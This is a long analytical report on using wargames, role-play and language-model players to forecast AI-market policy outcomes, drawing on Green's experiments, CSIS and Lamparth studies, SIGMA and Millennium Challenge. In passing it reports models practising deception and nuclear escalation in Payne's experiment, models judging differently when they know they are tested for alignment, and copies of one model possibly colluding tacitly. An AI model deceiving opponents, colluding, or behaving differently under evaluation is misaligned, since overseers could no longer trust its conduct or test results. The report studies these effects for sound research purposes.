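Erev, Roth and colleagues, and separately Goodwin, suggested in commentaries that game theorists might do better with other kinds of conflict. In response, Green looked for types that game theorists had written about when he chose his three new disputes. The game theorists' average accuracy rose to 39 percent, with 75 percent for the water dispute and zero for the takeover. The role-players averaged 63 percent.

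Green's results are also weak evidence about game theory itself. He found no evidence that the game theorists had built formal models of the disputes, so he tested what experts do when sent a problem, and many of them spent less than 40 minutes on it. A specialist with a month and good data might do much better.

Such a specialist could be useful in disputes like the one Green left out in 2005, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a product and nobody represented the customers. The game theorists were right 84 percent of the time and the role-players 76 percent. Green cites the economist Herbert Gintis, who argues that people act like self-interested calculators in anonymous markets but behave quite differently when they deal with one another strategically. One case can't establish the rule, but it offers some support for leaving an AI company's routine sales to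 a formula.

Hindsight could also have affected the experiments. Green compiled most of the lists of possible decisions after the disputes had ended, and someone who knows the outcome may unintentionally hint at it. But the people using unaided judgement read the same material and did little better than chance, so any hints can't have been obvious.

In *Embroiled in a conflict*, his reply to the commentators, Green invited supporters of game theory to repeat the study. A brief search found no independent replication, and Green and Armstrong did the 2005 and 2011 follow-ups themselves. The gap between 31 and 62 percent is large enough to take seriously, but a method this promising should have attracted other teams in more than twenty years.

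Each of Green's disputes also ended in a single decision, whereas players in a market wargame make a series of them. If players had an independent 62 percent chance of matching the real decision in each of three turns, they would match all three only 24 percent of the time. So officials should trust the players' first response to a policy more than the state of the market at the end of the game.

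### A randomised trial inside a wargame

In early 2023, CSIS researchers compared two groups of players who had received different information, rather than comparing players with real people. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the games as a randomised controlled trial, the method doctors use to test drugs.

The 29 players, split between two exercises, each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played the leaders of Green State, whose ally was in a territorial dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. CSIS invented the countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of China or Russia, and it decided Purple State's moves in advance so that both groups faced the same crisis.

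Players were randomly assigned to two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple State had built AI into its armed forces and government, while the other was told that this was unknown. The briefings were otherwise identical. In the first of three rounds, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, with six each for diplomacy, information, military action and economics.

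The groups' choices did not differ to a statistically significant degree. CSIS concludes that this contradicts the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the trial was too small to support such a broad claim. If 40 percent of one group and 70 percent of the other really favoured a particular response, researchers with about 15 players in each group would miss that difference more often than not. The players also discussed the crisis with others in their group, so their choices weren't independent.

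The discussions did differ. Players who didn't know Purple State's capabilities put more effort into diplomatic contact to reduce the uncertainty. A menu of 24 options may have hidden that difference, and a researcher who recorded only the choices would have missed it.

The design would work well for AI markets. Half the groups could learn that a purchase fund will last one year and the other half that it will last five, with everything else the same. Randomisation would show whether the longer promise changed what the players did, but not whether real companies would react the same way. That requires comparing the players' decisions with real ones, as Green did.

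### Language models in the players' seats

Thirty groups of experienced people are hard to recruit, so researchers have begun using language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as players. The early results are now mainly of historical interest. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. In the game, the experts advised the US president during a crisis with China near Taiwan, and each model simulated whole teams of advisers.

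GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models were less like the experts. Lamparth and colleagues say the models' simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony", with hardly any of the argument expected in a real team. Describing all the advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their decisions.

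A more recent paper, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), compares six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, with groups of graduate students who were given the same briefings and choices in four crisis simulations. Three of the simulations were about international conflicts. The fourth was about an American wildfire, and its actors included Amazon, with Google and Microsoft sharing a role.

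The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' roughly 17 to 33 percent of the time. The second-round results were hardly better than that.

This is weaker evidence against the model than it sounds, because apparently only one group of students played each actor, so nobody knows how often a second group would have agreed with the first. If two human groups would agree only half the time, a model that agrees 54 percent of the time is doing about as well as another human group would. Solopova and colleagues would need several groups for each role to tell whether the model agrees with students less often than students agree with each other.

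Agreement was highest in the wildfire simulation. But helping after a disaster is a cooperative task, and the companies weren't setting prices or fighting over a contract. The models' explanations emphasised stability and coordination and included little reasoning about how to defeat an opponent. A model playing an AI company this way might accept a government's terms too readily.

Models can behave more ruthlessly in other settings. Solopova and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Payne in which leading models played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis and practised deception, signalling one thing and doing another. So a designer can't assume that models are generally too gentle, and should test them in the game being designed.

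### Machine opponents

Several organisations have run wargames in which an AI model plays against people. In the National Security Institute's Arctic game, ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés. The five-turn crisis began when a Russian drilling platform under naval escort anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard.

The attachés and outside experts on Russia found the model's behaviour coherent and often realistic. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the United Nations, banned Arctic oil exports and staged media footage, which divided the allies over whether to continue. But the experts thought it was too measured. It never made a direct nuclear threat or took the disproportionate or personal risks they associate with Vladimir Putin.

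The National Security Institute attributes this partly to its own instructions, which included a penalty for escalation and described Russia's institutions but not its leader's temperament. A designer could easily make the same mistake with an AI company. If the instructions list revenue, costs and market share, the player will probably act like a sensible manager, while the real founder might turn down a profitable contract on principle or spend everything on beating one rival.

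In July 2026, members of Congress played against a more specialised opponent, an AI agent called Red Kraken. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent drew on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and won a target by having three more tokens there than its opponent. The agent first attacked West Coast ports, then moved to software that the American players had left undefended.

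CSIS considers the agent effective at mimicking Beijing but doesn't describe testing this. Attacks on undefended targets are little evidence of it, because any competent opponent would make them. CSIS could have hidden a tenth of the documented operations from the agent and checked whether the agent predicted them better than one that knew nothing about China. The exercise is still useful, because a weakness that a machine can find is worth fixing even if China would have attacked a different one. Similarly, a model playing an AI company could search a draft export rule for loopholes without behaving much like Nvidia.

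The CIA's Snow Globe project mainly tests how people and machines work together. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 game in which six people each had an AI assistant with a particular character, such as Pacifist or Aggressor. Three-quarters of those who answered a survey said the assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. With six players, that must mean three of four respondents.

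Snow Globe is more relevant to market games as software. It lets players make any move they can describe, so a game could include mergers and threats, which a laboratory market has to leave out. It can also write injects, judge results and repeat a fully automated game many times. But a model's rulings as umpire would reflect assumptions about markets, as a human umpire's do, and the same assumptions would affect every run.

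### What hundreds of runs can and can't fix

Machine players would let organisers change one rule at a time and replay the game. Suppose they run a market game 200 times with a purchase fund for secure models and 200 times with a fixed price. If the fund succeeds in 60 percent of its runs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, much smaller than it would be with 30 groups of people. They could then change the number of companies or the length of the contract and rerun the game the same afternoon.

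The margin of error covers only random variation between runs, though. If a model accepts government contracts 90 percent of the time and real executives would accept them 60 percent of the time, more runs will make the 90 percent estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 60.

Comparisons between rules can still be valid despite such a bias if it affects both rules equally. Lamparth and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging. The experts' choices changed with China's behaviour but not with the accuracy of an AI weapon or the training of its crew. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern, even though they matched the experts on only about half the individual actions. GPT-3.5 matched far more actions but, unlike the experts, also reacted to crew training. The model that best imitates people's usual choices may therefore be the wrong one for testing a change in policy.

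Uniform behaviour among AI players is a particular danger in a simulated market. In an early trial with a small model, Brennan and colleagues were surprised by how similarly their personalised assistants behaved. The assistants often drifted toward diplomacy, whatever characters they were given. If copies of one model play three rival companies, each may guess what the others will do and keep its effort low without communicating. The organisers could mistake this for evidence that real companies would collude. They should use models from different developers and try swapping the companies' private sheets. If the cautious company and the reckless one behave as they did before the swap, the sheets aren't affecting their decisions.

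Small changes in wording can also alter the results. When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities to the briefing, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often. Newer models may handle instructions better, but organisers can easily check by writing ten versions of the briefing. If the fund beats the fixed price in only six of them, the result depends too much on wording for officials to rely on it.

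A model's training data probably includes accounts of auctions, price wars and well-known experiments, so it may also repeat the expected textbook result where real executives would act differently. Being tested can change a model's choices too, as *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports in the case of war. A model that treats the game as a test of its own ethics might have its company put safety ahead of profit, and officials would then conclude that the market needs less regulation than it does. Games about AI markets have a further problem, because a model may play the company that developed it, as Gemini did when it made decisions for Google in the wildfire simulation.

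Green excluded participants who correctly identified a disguised dispute. Models are much harder to screen this way because they may have read both the newspaper reports and Green's papers. A fair test would use disputes that are still open, such as a contract negotiation between an AI company and a government agency. Organisers could run ten simulations with students and several hundred with models, then seal the forecasts before the outcome is known. After 20 or 30 disputes, they would know which players to trust and for what kinds of decision. Green also called for more research on unresolved conflicts, and the outcomes of disputes involving AI companies would often be known within months.

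## What limits the method when technology changes quickly

The AI market changes so quickly that a game about it can be out of date before anyone reads its report. That speed also makes forecasts about AI companies easy to check.

### How quickly the assumptions age

Gertz and Kilcrease published their paper in May 2026, so the lessons a designer would have taken from it can now be checked against six months of events. In the months they spent researching and writing it, they saw AI agents go from a niche tool to a possible threat to the whole business-software industry.

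The assumption about company finances became outdated fastest. The paper repeats a projection that Anthropic would become profitable in 2028, but by September the company expected its second profitable quarter in a row (The Irish Times, *Anthropic tells investors it will be profitable for second straight quarter*, 2026). This doesn't strictly refute the projection, because the profit is "adjusted" and the company's 80 percent margin excludes the cost of training its models (Dina, *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes a thriving business with $441 billion of commitments.

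Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and went public on 19 November, as the Associated Press reported in "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (November 2026). A role sheet from May would describe the head of a private, loss-making company that needs revenue before a share sale. A December role sheet should give the same player public shareholders, plenty of cash and enormous bills. She would be playing a different role, and might care less about a government contract or need it more.

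The paper's finding that Chinese models were used mainly at small start-ups also looks dated. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives figures from an investigation that two House committees published in November. Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and it thinks replacing one of the models could take six months.

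Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, because both run free open-weight models. If a game measured market share by revenue, the Chinese developers' share at these two companies would be zero. An official could not stop the companies from using the models by barring Chinese suppliers, because they have none.

The paper may have been wrong about this from the start, since the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee found that much of US companies' use of Chinese models is hard to track. The committees' Republican chairmen were also arguing against Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which are too few to show how common the practice is.

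A third assumption in the paper, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are competing for the lead, has held up. In "Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon" (November 2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis still ranked them in the top three places, with Anthropic first and Google third. Google had been first three weeks earlier. A designer writing a game in May could safely have assumed three close rivals, but not a particular leader.

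### How long a game takes

The SIGMA games, which the US military ran on Vietnam in the 1960s, each took almost 1,000 hours of work to design and run, or about five weeks for a team of five. Writing up the results usually takes longer. HHS had a draft report on Crimson Contagion two months after the exercise, but CNAS played its chip game in April 2021 and published in 2022, at least eight months later. A fast team might need three or four months to get from the first meeting to a published report, and a slow team might need a year. Even the fast team would probably publish after a rival had overtaken the scenario's leading model.

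Old data are a familiar problem in military games too. Defense One (2022) reported that too many of these games used outdated or inaccurate data, and blamed the Pentagon's habit of contracting out game design.

Some knowledge goes out of date slowly, even when technology changes quickly. The players in the CNAS trade game foresaw how most governments would first react to Trump's tariffs, although they didn't know what the tariffs would be. How a company bargains when it has one large customer may change less than its revenue does. Designers can keep the numbers on a separate page and update them in the week before play. They should also reread the role sheets then, because Anthropic's finances changed enough to alter what its chief executive would want.

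### One game follows one path

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI models play two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. Their study shows how much of a game's result can depend on one detail, even if the game's data are perfect.

In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one state, Red, some tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again. In the third version, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. In Payne's experiment, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulations. The first two versions differed from Payne's experiment in at least two ways. Their players had no assigned goals and could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and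 Dawson acknowledge that they can't tell which difference mattered after only a few runs of each version.

They are just as critical of games with human players. Most of the "analytic" wargames they reviewed had not adequately measured statistical significance, accounted for errors and biases, or run enough control games. Players, umpires and rules all vary at once, and players feel a pressure to act that real decision-makers may not. Controlling for everything would be prohibitively expensive. Testing every combination of just five yes-or-no choices, such as whether companies can merge and whether the purchase fund is large, would take 320 sessions if each of the 32 combinations were played ten times.

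A few sessions give a poor estimate of how likely an outcome is. The retired Navy commander Phillip Pournelle told a panel that Seapower (2023) covered that one well-designed game predicts "'a' future, not 'the' future". If no company moves abroad in three sessions, the true chance of a move could still be as high as 63 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After ten sessions without a move, it could still be as high as 26 percent. But one session in which a company does move abroad shows that somebody in that position can think of the move and find a reason to make it.

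### What would never occur to you

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic argument for using games to find possibilities. He wrote in a 1987 essay that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him" (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2020).

Opposing players help because they have different information and goals, and a good reason to look for what an official has missed. An official drafting a rule on Chinese models might consider bans, safety tests and warning labels. A player who runs a delivery company on 25 of those models has to keep filling orders. She might retrain one slightly, rename it and register it as American. The official then has to decide what makes a model Chinese, and can do so before the question comes up in court.

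Schelling also thought games were good at showing the difference between words and actions. He quotes President Kennedy as saying that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev paid no attention to words and had "to see you move". In a market game, officials can easily ignore a company's threat to build its next data centre abroad, but they will take it more seriously once the company's player spends a third of her budget on land for it.

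*Wargame players don't know that they don't know* (2019), a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, argues that people can't reliably predict their own decisions in circumstances they have never experienced. The problem is worst for events such as nuclear war. Officials should therefore be wary of games about a company whose AI models do all its research, since nobody has ever run such a company. Experienced players should be better at predicting how they would negotiate a contract or respond to a cheaper rival, because these are ordinary parts of business.

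Officials can also give too much weight to an outcome they have seen in a game. An official who watched a company move to Abu Dhabi in one session may remember it better than nine sessions in which every company stayed in California. Becca Wasser, then head of CNAS's gaming lab, said that users should always pair game results with other research (Gordon 2023, *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*).

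### The designer's starting position

Some apparent discoveries are assumptions that the designer put into the game. CSIS gives the example of a crisis game that begins with China mobilised and committed to war, while American forces are out of position and American politicians are divided. China then wins every time. Designers of AI games can do the same without noticing. Players will spend the day on how to control a monopoly if one developer starts a year ahead, and on racing and collusion if three start level.

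*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's political-military games, describes how two RAND divisions built games in the 1950s that had opposite outcomes on the use of nuclear weapons. A general who attended only one of them could have left very confident in the wrong lesson.

Defenders of wargames reply that a written study is easier to rig. An extract from a book on nuclear strategy, published by Macmillan, argues that players make mistakes, become emotionally involved and do things nobody planned. That is true, but readers of a study know that the writer chose the conclusion, whereas a game result produced by the designer's assumption looks like something the players discovered.

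The remedy is to change the starting position and play again. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a RAND crisis game whose organisers could change key variables and rerun it. For AI markets, even two starting positions would help a great deal. If a purchase fund works with three equal companies but fails when one company leads, officials learn which kind of market their policy needs.

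### Who gains from the lesson

Almost everyone who can afford to run a game about AI has an interest in the result. Lux Capital invests in technology companies and may benefit when officials decide that start-ups deserve more public money. The CSIS essay on using AI in wargames has three writers, one of whom works for Scale AI, which sells AI services to the government. League and Dawson propose a large research programme that would need the national laboratories, including their own. CNAS paid for the Gertz and Kilcrease paper with a grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that funds work on AI risks, though CNAS says it keeps full control of its research.

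These interests are public, and they don't show that the work is wrong. CSIS warns that it is often unclear who funds a game, which is worse because readers don't know what to watch for.

Players have interests as well. An AI company's head of policy, playing a chief executive while real officials watch, could reject every contract with a safety condition to convince them that such conditions never work. Gertz and Kilcrease, who want antitrust law to take account of national security, admit that companies too often use national security to argue for softer rules. Agencies likewise put their own interests first when a game threatens their budgets or favourite weapons.

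Excluding everyone with an interest would also exclude most of the people who understand the industry. A lobbyist's performance is useful as long as the organisers treat it as lobbying, because the real company will probably make the same argument in Congress. The organisers could repeat the game with former executives who have sold their shares. If they accept the contract that the current executive refused, officials should doubt the refusal.

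### What rivals can say in front of each other

The best-informed executives may also be the least free to talk. American antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices or rig bids, and a conversation about future prices can become evidence of an agreement, even if the participants call it a game. In the earlier invented example, three companies agreed to do almost no secure work and split the government's fund. If real rivals rehearsed that deal using their own figures, a prosecutor would probably want to examine the transcript.

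Securities law adds another problem. A listed company that gives investors important unpublished information generally has to publish it, unless the investors have agreed to keep it confidential, and anyone who trades on such information risks prosecution. Now that Anthropic is listed, its executives have to consider these rules before they discuss a delayed model or a chip shortage in front of an investor. Companies also have trade secrets, and some of their government work is classified.

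Several legal routes exist, though none suits a one-day game perfectly:

- Companies can describe a planned exchange to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The letter doesn't stop private parties from suing.
- Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence. Participants get a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement, while officials supervise them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement for medical supplies in August 2020, about five months after the national emergency began. That is far too slow for one game but might be worthwhile for a permanent series.
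- Players can sign confidentiality agreements, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that companies give them.

A fourth route would be the antitrust guidance that Gertz and Kilcrease propose, which would protect cooperation on safety. It would help with a game about a dangerous model, but it would probably not cover a game about the prices, bids and mergers that they want players to explore.

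The simplest solution is to keep real secrets out of the game. Organisers can invent the companies and their accounts, recruit former executives, and have an antitrust lawyer stop any discussion that turns to real prices. Current executives could play in separate sessions and send sealed moves through the umpire. Students who acted out real disputes forecast them fairly well, so the absence of some of the industry's stars may not matter much. The lack of true cost figures is a bigger problem, because officials need to know whether a secure model costs twice as much or only a tenth more. An agency could ask each company for its costs privately and give the designer only a range.

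### SIGMA: a correct warning that changed little

A game can avoid all these problems and still have no effect. The SIGMA games ran from 1962 to 1967. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) lists top-ranking players, including the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and the Air Force general Curtis LeMay. The archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* describes a four-day game in April 1964, with three teams of about 15 people and umpires who could rule as they thought best.

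The games ended in much the same way even when the scenarios, rules and players changed. In the games, American bombing failed to break North Vietnam, and the United States got stuck in a long war that did it great political damage at home and abroad. After the first game in 1962, the organisers warned that American troops, once sent, would "be there for some time". *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) reports that General Earle Wheeler headed the team that played North Vietnam in a game in late summer 1964. A few months later the United States began sustained bombing.

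The games led John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, the under secretary of state, to lose confidence in bombing. Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. But LeMay, Bundy and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, dismissed the games as useless and biased. LeMay's side complained that the games gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara thought they put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson.

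The sceptics were badly wrong about Vietnam, but their objection was hard to answer because the umpires decided how much the bombing hurt. Ball couldn't point to a rule and ask LeMay which number he disputed. The agreement between the games is also weaker evidence if the same agency's umpires held the same beliefs throughout. People remember SIGMA because it turned out to be right, but an official in 1964 had no sure way to tell it from a game that was wrong.

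### Millennium Challenge: a result the organisers reversed

Officials ignored the result of the SIGMA games afterwards, whereas the organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002 changed its result during play. The $250 million exercise tested new American ideas about fast, coordinated warfare. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy force, Red. He used unconventional tactics, including attacks from commercial ships, and defeated the American naval group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

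In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper reports that the control group then ruled he had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or amphibious ship. It reached that number by working backwards from the smallest number of ships that the American side, Blue, needed to continue. The control group also changed the rules for night fighting repeatedly within a few days, and one version let Blue's land forces, but not Red's, start combat at night. From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders directly to Red's units, so Blue no longer faced an independent opponent. He also reports that Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors than would have existed even if the first batch had arrived a year early.

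The organisers restarted the exercise because real troops were taking part on a fixed schedule, and ending at the first defeat would have wasted most of the money. Van Riper himself thought some of the restrictions made little difference. Restarting a game is reasonable if the organisers record the first result and don't present the second as a test that Blue passed. Van Riper wrote that "absolutely no conclusions" should follow from Blue's apparent success at missile defence.

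A market game could run into the same trouble early in the day. Suppose a company releases its best model openly in the first turn, prices collapse, and the purchase fund the game was meant to discuss becomes pointless. The umpire will want to undo the release because twelve people are booked until five. If she does, she should tell the players, write down why, and put the collapse at the top of the report.

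### Results that stay in the drawer

Van Riper finished his report in August 2002, but the public could not read it until November 2024. A researcher had requested it in 2013, and five agencies reviewed the request before the Pentagon released part of the report.

Officials inside the Pentagon have trouble finding wargame results too. A 2015 review, quoted by the Modern War Institute at West Point, found that results weren't shared with other parts of the department or with senior leaders. The Pentagon created a digital repository in response, but in 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found much the same problem. Its report, *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts*, says that wargame data was scattered across systems that don't share with one another and that there was no common calendar of upcoming games. The Pentagon had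 also never assessed the risks of relying on outside contractors.

GAO made ten recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed with all of them. It has since completed three, all on standards for training wargamers. The three on sharing data and schedules are still open, and by December 2025 the Pentagon had not told GAO what had happened to the study meant to address them.

Sharing game results quickly is especially important for AI markets, because the officials who need them work in different departments. Commerce handles chip exports, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission handle mergers, and the Pentagon buys models. If the Pentagon learns in a game that companies abandon a purchase fund after a merger, the lawyers reviewing a real merger should hear about it that week.

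### Playing again, with the rules on the table

When a market changes quickly, the obvious response is to play short games every few months. RAND's Day After series shows that this pace is realistic, although nobody in those games had to keep company accounts. CSIS also prefers several short games to one expensive game that is "too big to fail". Each time the organisers update the market, they should have a second group play the old version. If both groups refuse a government contract, for example, the update probably isn't the reason. If only the group playing the new version refuses, the update might be the reason, and another pair of sessions would be worth running. Repetition improved the accuracy of role-play in Green's experiments, but nobody has shown that officials who play every quarter make better policy.

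Publishing the rules would help with several problems. Jacquelyn Schneider told the Hoover Institution that she had to publish the design and data of her three-year series of games so that others could replicate it, something the Pentagon generally doesn't do. With published rules, LeMay would have had to name the number he disagreed with, and the umpires could have changed it and played again. Organisers can protect a company's secrets by publishing the formulas with invented figures.

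Everyone should also write down predictions before play, some about the game, such as whether a company will accept the contract, and some about the real market six months later. Organisers can score each prediction by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the company refuses, an official who gave a 90 percent chance that it would accept scores 0.81, while someone who said 50 percent scores 0.25. The scores make it harder to claim afterwards that the result was obvious. Organisers can also help protect the game from its critics by asking each senior player to write down beforehand what result would change his mind. Bundy might have found SIGMA harder to dismiss if he had done this.

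Finally, officials can tie a policy to a market signal instead of a date. The signal could be the sales of one of Nvidia's foreign rivals, and a game is a good place to choose the threshold. California's minimum permit price is some evidence that automatic rules can work, because officials didn't have to agree on a new response each time demand for permits was weak.

The signal has to measure the right thing. Spending, for example, would completely miss the Chinese models that Airbnb and DoorDash use. The signal also has to arrive early enough for officials to act. Suppose the share of customer-service systems running on Chinese models doubles every six months, and replacing a model takes six months, as DoorDash estimates for one of its own. To keep the share below 20 percent, officials have to act at 10 percent, when the problem still looks small and the companies will say that nothing is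 wrong.
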